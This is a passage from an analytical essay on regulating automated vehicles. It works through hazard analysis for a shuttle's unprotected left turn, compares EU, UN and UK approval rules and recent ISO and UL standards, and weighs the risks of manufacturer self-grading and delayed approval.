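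Burton and McDermid want such findings to feed into system-theoretic hazard analyses. The best known of these, Nancy Leveson's Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst draws the system as a hierarchy in which, for example, an authority constrains a company, the company constrains its software, and the software controls the brakes. The analyst then asks when each command would be dangerous.

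One command in the left turn, "start turning", is obviously dangerous if an oncoming car is too close. If the shuttle needs six seconds to clear the oncoming lane, a car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. The developer might therefore let the shuttle start whenever the nearest oncoming car is at least 83 metres away.

Given the finding about the waving pedestrian, the analyst asks what happens if the shuttle has to stop halfway through its turn. Suppose the pedestrian starts walking four seconds into the turn, and the shuttle stops across the oncoming lane. The oncoming car is now 28 metres away. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs 37 metres to stop. It therefore hits the shuttle, even though the shuttle followed its rules about both the car and the pedestrian and no component failed.

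The developer can prevent this by requiring a gap of 83 + 37 = 120 metres, so that the shuttle can stop at any point in the turn. For cars at 70 km/h, the same calculation gives 177 metres. With this requirement, the shuttle will wait longer for a gap and cannot use junctions where it can't see that far. The operator can also monitor how often a shuttle stops in the oncoming lane.

An experienced analyst might have thought of this without a complexity assessment. Burton and McDermid also acknowledge that STPA does not yet model uncertainty or the effects that pass between technology, management and regulation. They leave these extensions to future research, so their claim that the assessment would help analysts find more causes remains untested.

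### Three choices when standards fall short

Published safety standards represent what an industry agrees on, and Burton and McDermid regard them as the lower bound of best practice for liability purposes. But standards take years to write, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. Burton and McDermid therefore give regulators three choices, and a single shuttle service could face all three at different junctions.

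A regulator can restrict the function or its surroundings enough that existing standards can be used to assess it, and could then require an independent assessment against those standards. For example, the regulator might let the shuttle turn left only where traffic lights stop both the oncoming cars and the pedestrians. The developer would no longer need a rule about gaps, but the shuttle would still have to detect people who cross on red. ISO 21448 would apply, although it would still not set a numerical threshold for the remaining unknowns.

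As with the flooded underpass, a restriction can move risk to the detour. If the shuttle replaces a left turn with three right turns round the block, and every turn takes it over one pedestrian crossing, it goes over three crossings instead of one.

Where no standard fits, a regulator can accept equivalent measures, provided the manufacturer justifies that they achieve an equivalent level of residual risk. Burton and McDermid think outcome-based standards would help here, because these set out the criteria a system must fulfil and the evidence expected, but leave the technical solution open. They see the 2022 British safety case proposal as a framework of this kind. Under it, the manufacturer would write a "Safe and Ethical Operating Concept" explaining how the vehicle will obey road rules, avoid collisions that would be its fault, and enter and leave its ODD. The manufacturer would then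 provide evidence that the vehicle does so.

The shuttle company could use this route for junctions with a clear view of at least 120 metres. Some assurance uncertainty would remain, and Burton and McDermid want regulators to compensate for it in the conditions of approval. An authority might begin with ten shuttles in daylight, each making 40 such turns a day, for a total of 20,000 turns after 50 days. If no shuttle had stopped in the oncoming lane, the authority could be 95 per cent confident that shuttles do so in fewer than one turn in 6,700. That would be useful evidence about a precursor to crashes, but far too little to establish the rate of fatal ones.

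Deciding what the measures must be equivalent to is difficult in practice. Complying with ISO 26262 does not give a car a known accident rate, so the authority has to choose a benchmark itself, such as a careful human driver. It should also be more reluctant to accept equivalent measures for a system that scores badly on monitoring, because a conditional approval relies on someone noticing when the conditions no longer suffice.

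The remaining choice is prohibition. At a junction where parked vans limit the view to 60 metres, the company cannot justify the turn, so the authority forbids it there. If the shuttle could not reliably recognise such junctions, the authority might have to forbid all unprotected left turns. Burton and McDermid concede that prohibition may seem draconian and call it perhaps the ultimate sanction. They knew of regulators outside road transport who had started from prohibition, but saw a growing move towards more flexible approaches.

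Prohibition applies to systems that nobody can show to be safe enough, and some of these will in fact be safe. Burton and Herd describe a debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for camera-based obstacle detection. If the sceptics are right, a strict regulator would have to ban every vehicle that depends on it.

### Approval rules in December 2026

None of the main approval rules appears to require an assessment of task complexity as such, but the European Union, the United Nations and the United Kingdom each require or plan to require parts of one.

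| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation No. 185 | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system may drive | ODD that the manufacturer defines | ODD that the manufacturer defines | Locations and circumstances for which the vehicle passes a "self-driving test" |
| Safety benchmark | No more risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Safety principles based on careful and competent human drivers |
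| Safety argument | Manufacturer's documentation and safety concept | Safety case and safety management system | Details left to regulations |
| Outside check | Approval authority or its technical service | Authority reviews the safety case and audits the scenario analysis | Government authorises the vehicle |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) cites the complexity of automated driving systems as a reason for requiring documentation in addition to tests, but does not require anyone to rate that complexity. Manufacturers must select nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and the vehicle must cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in its ODD. These requirements cover much of what an assessor would want to know about the specification, but not how many scenarios the manufacturer may have failed to foresee.

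The regulation's own rules can also be incomplete. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator confirm it is safe. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while attempting such a manoeuvre. Read literally, the rule might not have prevented this, because the robotaxi had not yet resumed normal operation.

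EU countries may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year under the special scheme for driverless vehicles. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking. It caps the speed at 30 km/h, requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, and lets the approval authority set the pass/fail criteria. The rules took effect on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

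The Commission said it started with slow driving in car parks because the technology was available and UN rules on steering and braking now accommodated it. An authority that graded functions by task complexity would probably have started there too, so the decision is compatible with Burton and McDermid's approach, although the Commission was not applying it.

The forum for vehicle regulations voted for the UN regulation in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the contracting parties on 30 July that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do so. A parallel Global Technical Regulation serves as a non-binding template for countries such as the United States and China.

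Under both UN texts, authorities audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to ensure that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This audit comes closest to assessing task complexity, because the auditor has to consider what may be missing.

Shortly before the vote, experts were still discussing how far such an analysis should go. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would have to respond to insects if the definition included animals. The experts agreed to explore the question further after finalising the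 draft. A developer faces a similar decision when judging which aspects of a street need to be modelled.

Under mutual recognition, countries that apply the UN regulation accept one another's approvals, but a task that is easy to model on one country's roads may be harder to model on another's. When Switzerland asked whether the competency requirements for authorities also apply to an authority that receives an approval from abroad, the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The receiving country may therefore depend on reviewers who do not know its roads.

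A complexity assessment could become part of this system without a new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance that would advise manufacturers and authorities on evidence and harmonise how they apply the rules. The guidance could recommend that a safety case include ratings on the five dimensions and the reasons for them.

The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and in 2025 the government aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The Act ties the self-driving test to particular locations and circumstances, which suits an assessment of a function in its context. Ministers could probably ask for a complexity assessment without amending the Act, because it leaves much of the required evidence to be specified in later regulations.

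### What newer standards cover

In January 2023, Burton and McDermid knew of no standard, published or in development, that adequately addressed emergent complexity and resilience, by which they mean a system's ability to absorb unforeseen events. They also thought standards did not sufficiently cover both development and operation, and expected manufacturers to need more guidance on specific AI technologies and uses.

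Two of the documents then in preparation have since appeared. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers safety requirements for AI components, their training data, the assurance argument and measures during operation. This fills part of the gap in guidance on AI, but developers still have to adapt its general framework to functions such as pedestrian detection.

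ISO/TS 5083 followed in 2025 and covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems. It connects work on component faults, insufficient functions and cybersecurity, which earlier standards treated separately. It also considers safety after deployment, which narrows the gap between development and operation.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in March 2023. Burton and McDermid omit it from their overview of standards, although it addresses some of the same gaps. It sets out what a safety case should consider, including unknown hazards, and requires developers to use safety performance indicators to check whether their claims still hold during operation. But it does not set pass or fail criteria for a vehicle's performance, so a developer can follow it and still have no agreed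 level of acceptable risk.

Together, the three documents make Burton and McDermid's description of the gaps partly out of date, especially on AI and operation. Resilience remains harder to standardise because nobody can write a test for an unforeseen event. None of the documents appears to require a separate rating of task complexity.

### Duplication, self-grading and delay

An authority could use a complexity assessment before a system's design is complete to decide what evidence the safety case will need. The manufacturer then uses the safety case to argue that the finished system is safe. Much of the evidence would be the same in both, so a manufacturer might object that the assessment repeats the safety case it already has to write.

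An assessment can also point out claims that a safety case omits. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) offers a method for checking how well the evidence supports each claim. Such a check would find weak support for the claim that the shuttle leaves a sufficient gap. But if the safety case made no claim about stopping halfway through a turn, there would be no evidence to check. The best way to avoid duplication would be to keep the assessment short and refer to the safety case for evidence.

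Self-grading is a more serious problem, because a manufacturer that rates its own task as simple can expect fewer conditions. The EU's valet parking rules illustrate the risk. In some tests, the authority places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. A manufacturer whose car overlooks toddlers could therefore make the test easier by specifying a taller child. The rules limit this by requiring the car to avoid all collisions in its path and by letting the authority add test conditions.

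Authorities could limit self-grading in a similar way. They could rate the modelling difficulty of each common use case themselves and leave the manufacturer to supply evidence about its own system. They could also ask for ratings that later experience can contradict. Suppose the shuttle company predicts that its fleet will encounter two new triggering conditions in the first 10,000 km, and it encounters nine. If the expected number were two and the conditions occurred independently, the chance of nine or more would be below one in 4,000, so the authority would have good reason to reopen the rating. The company might not report all nine, so the authority would also need access to the recordings.

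Delaying approval can lead to more deaths if the new system is safer than the drivers it replaces. Suppose a city's taxis cause four deaths a year and automated taxis would cause two. An assessment that delays them by three months then leads to half an extra death on average. But if the automated taxis would cause eight deaths a year, and nobody noticed the problem until a year after launch, immediate approval would lead to four extra deaths. An assessment that always detected such a system would save lives on average if the chance that the taxis were this dangerous exceeded one in nine. If it detected only half of such systems, the chance would have to exceed one in five.

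The calculation requires knowing how likely the system is to be safer, which is usually what the authority is trying to find out. The case against delay is therefore stronger for a company with a long record on similar streets than for a newcomer with good simulations. An authority can also reduce the downside of waiting by letting a small fleet drive the easier routes while reviewers examine the harder ones.

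Burton and McDermid doubt that it is ethically tolerable to compare human errors directly with systematic errors by machines, and they want regulators to look beyond accident rates. Someone whose life the safer taxis would save could reasonably reply that the number of deaths matters more to them than the kind of error. That is a good reason to keep the assessment short and to prefer restrictions to prohibition, but only if somebody has shown that the taxis are safer.
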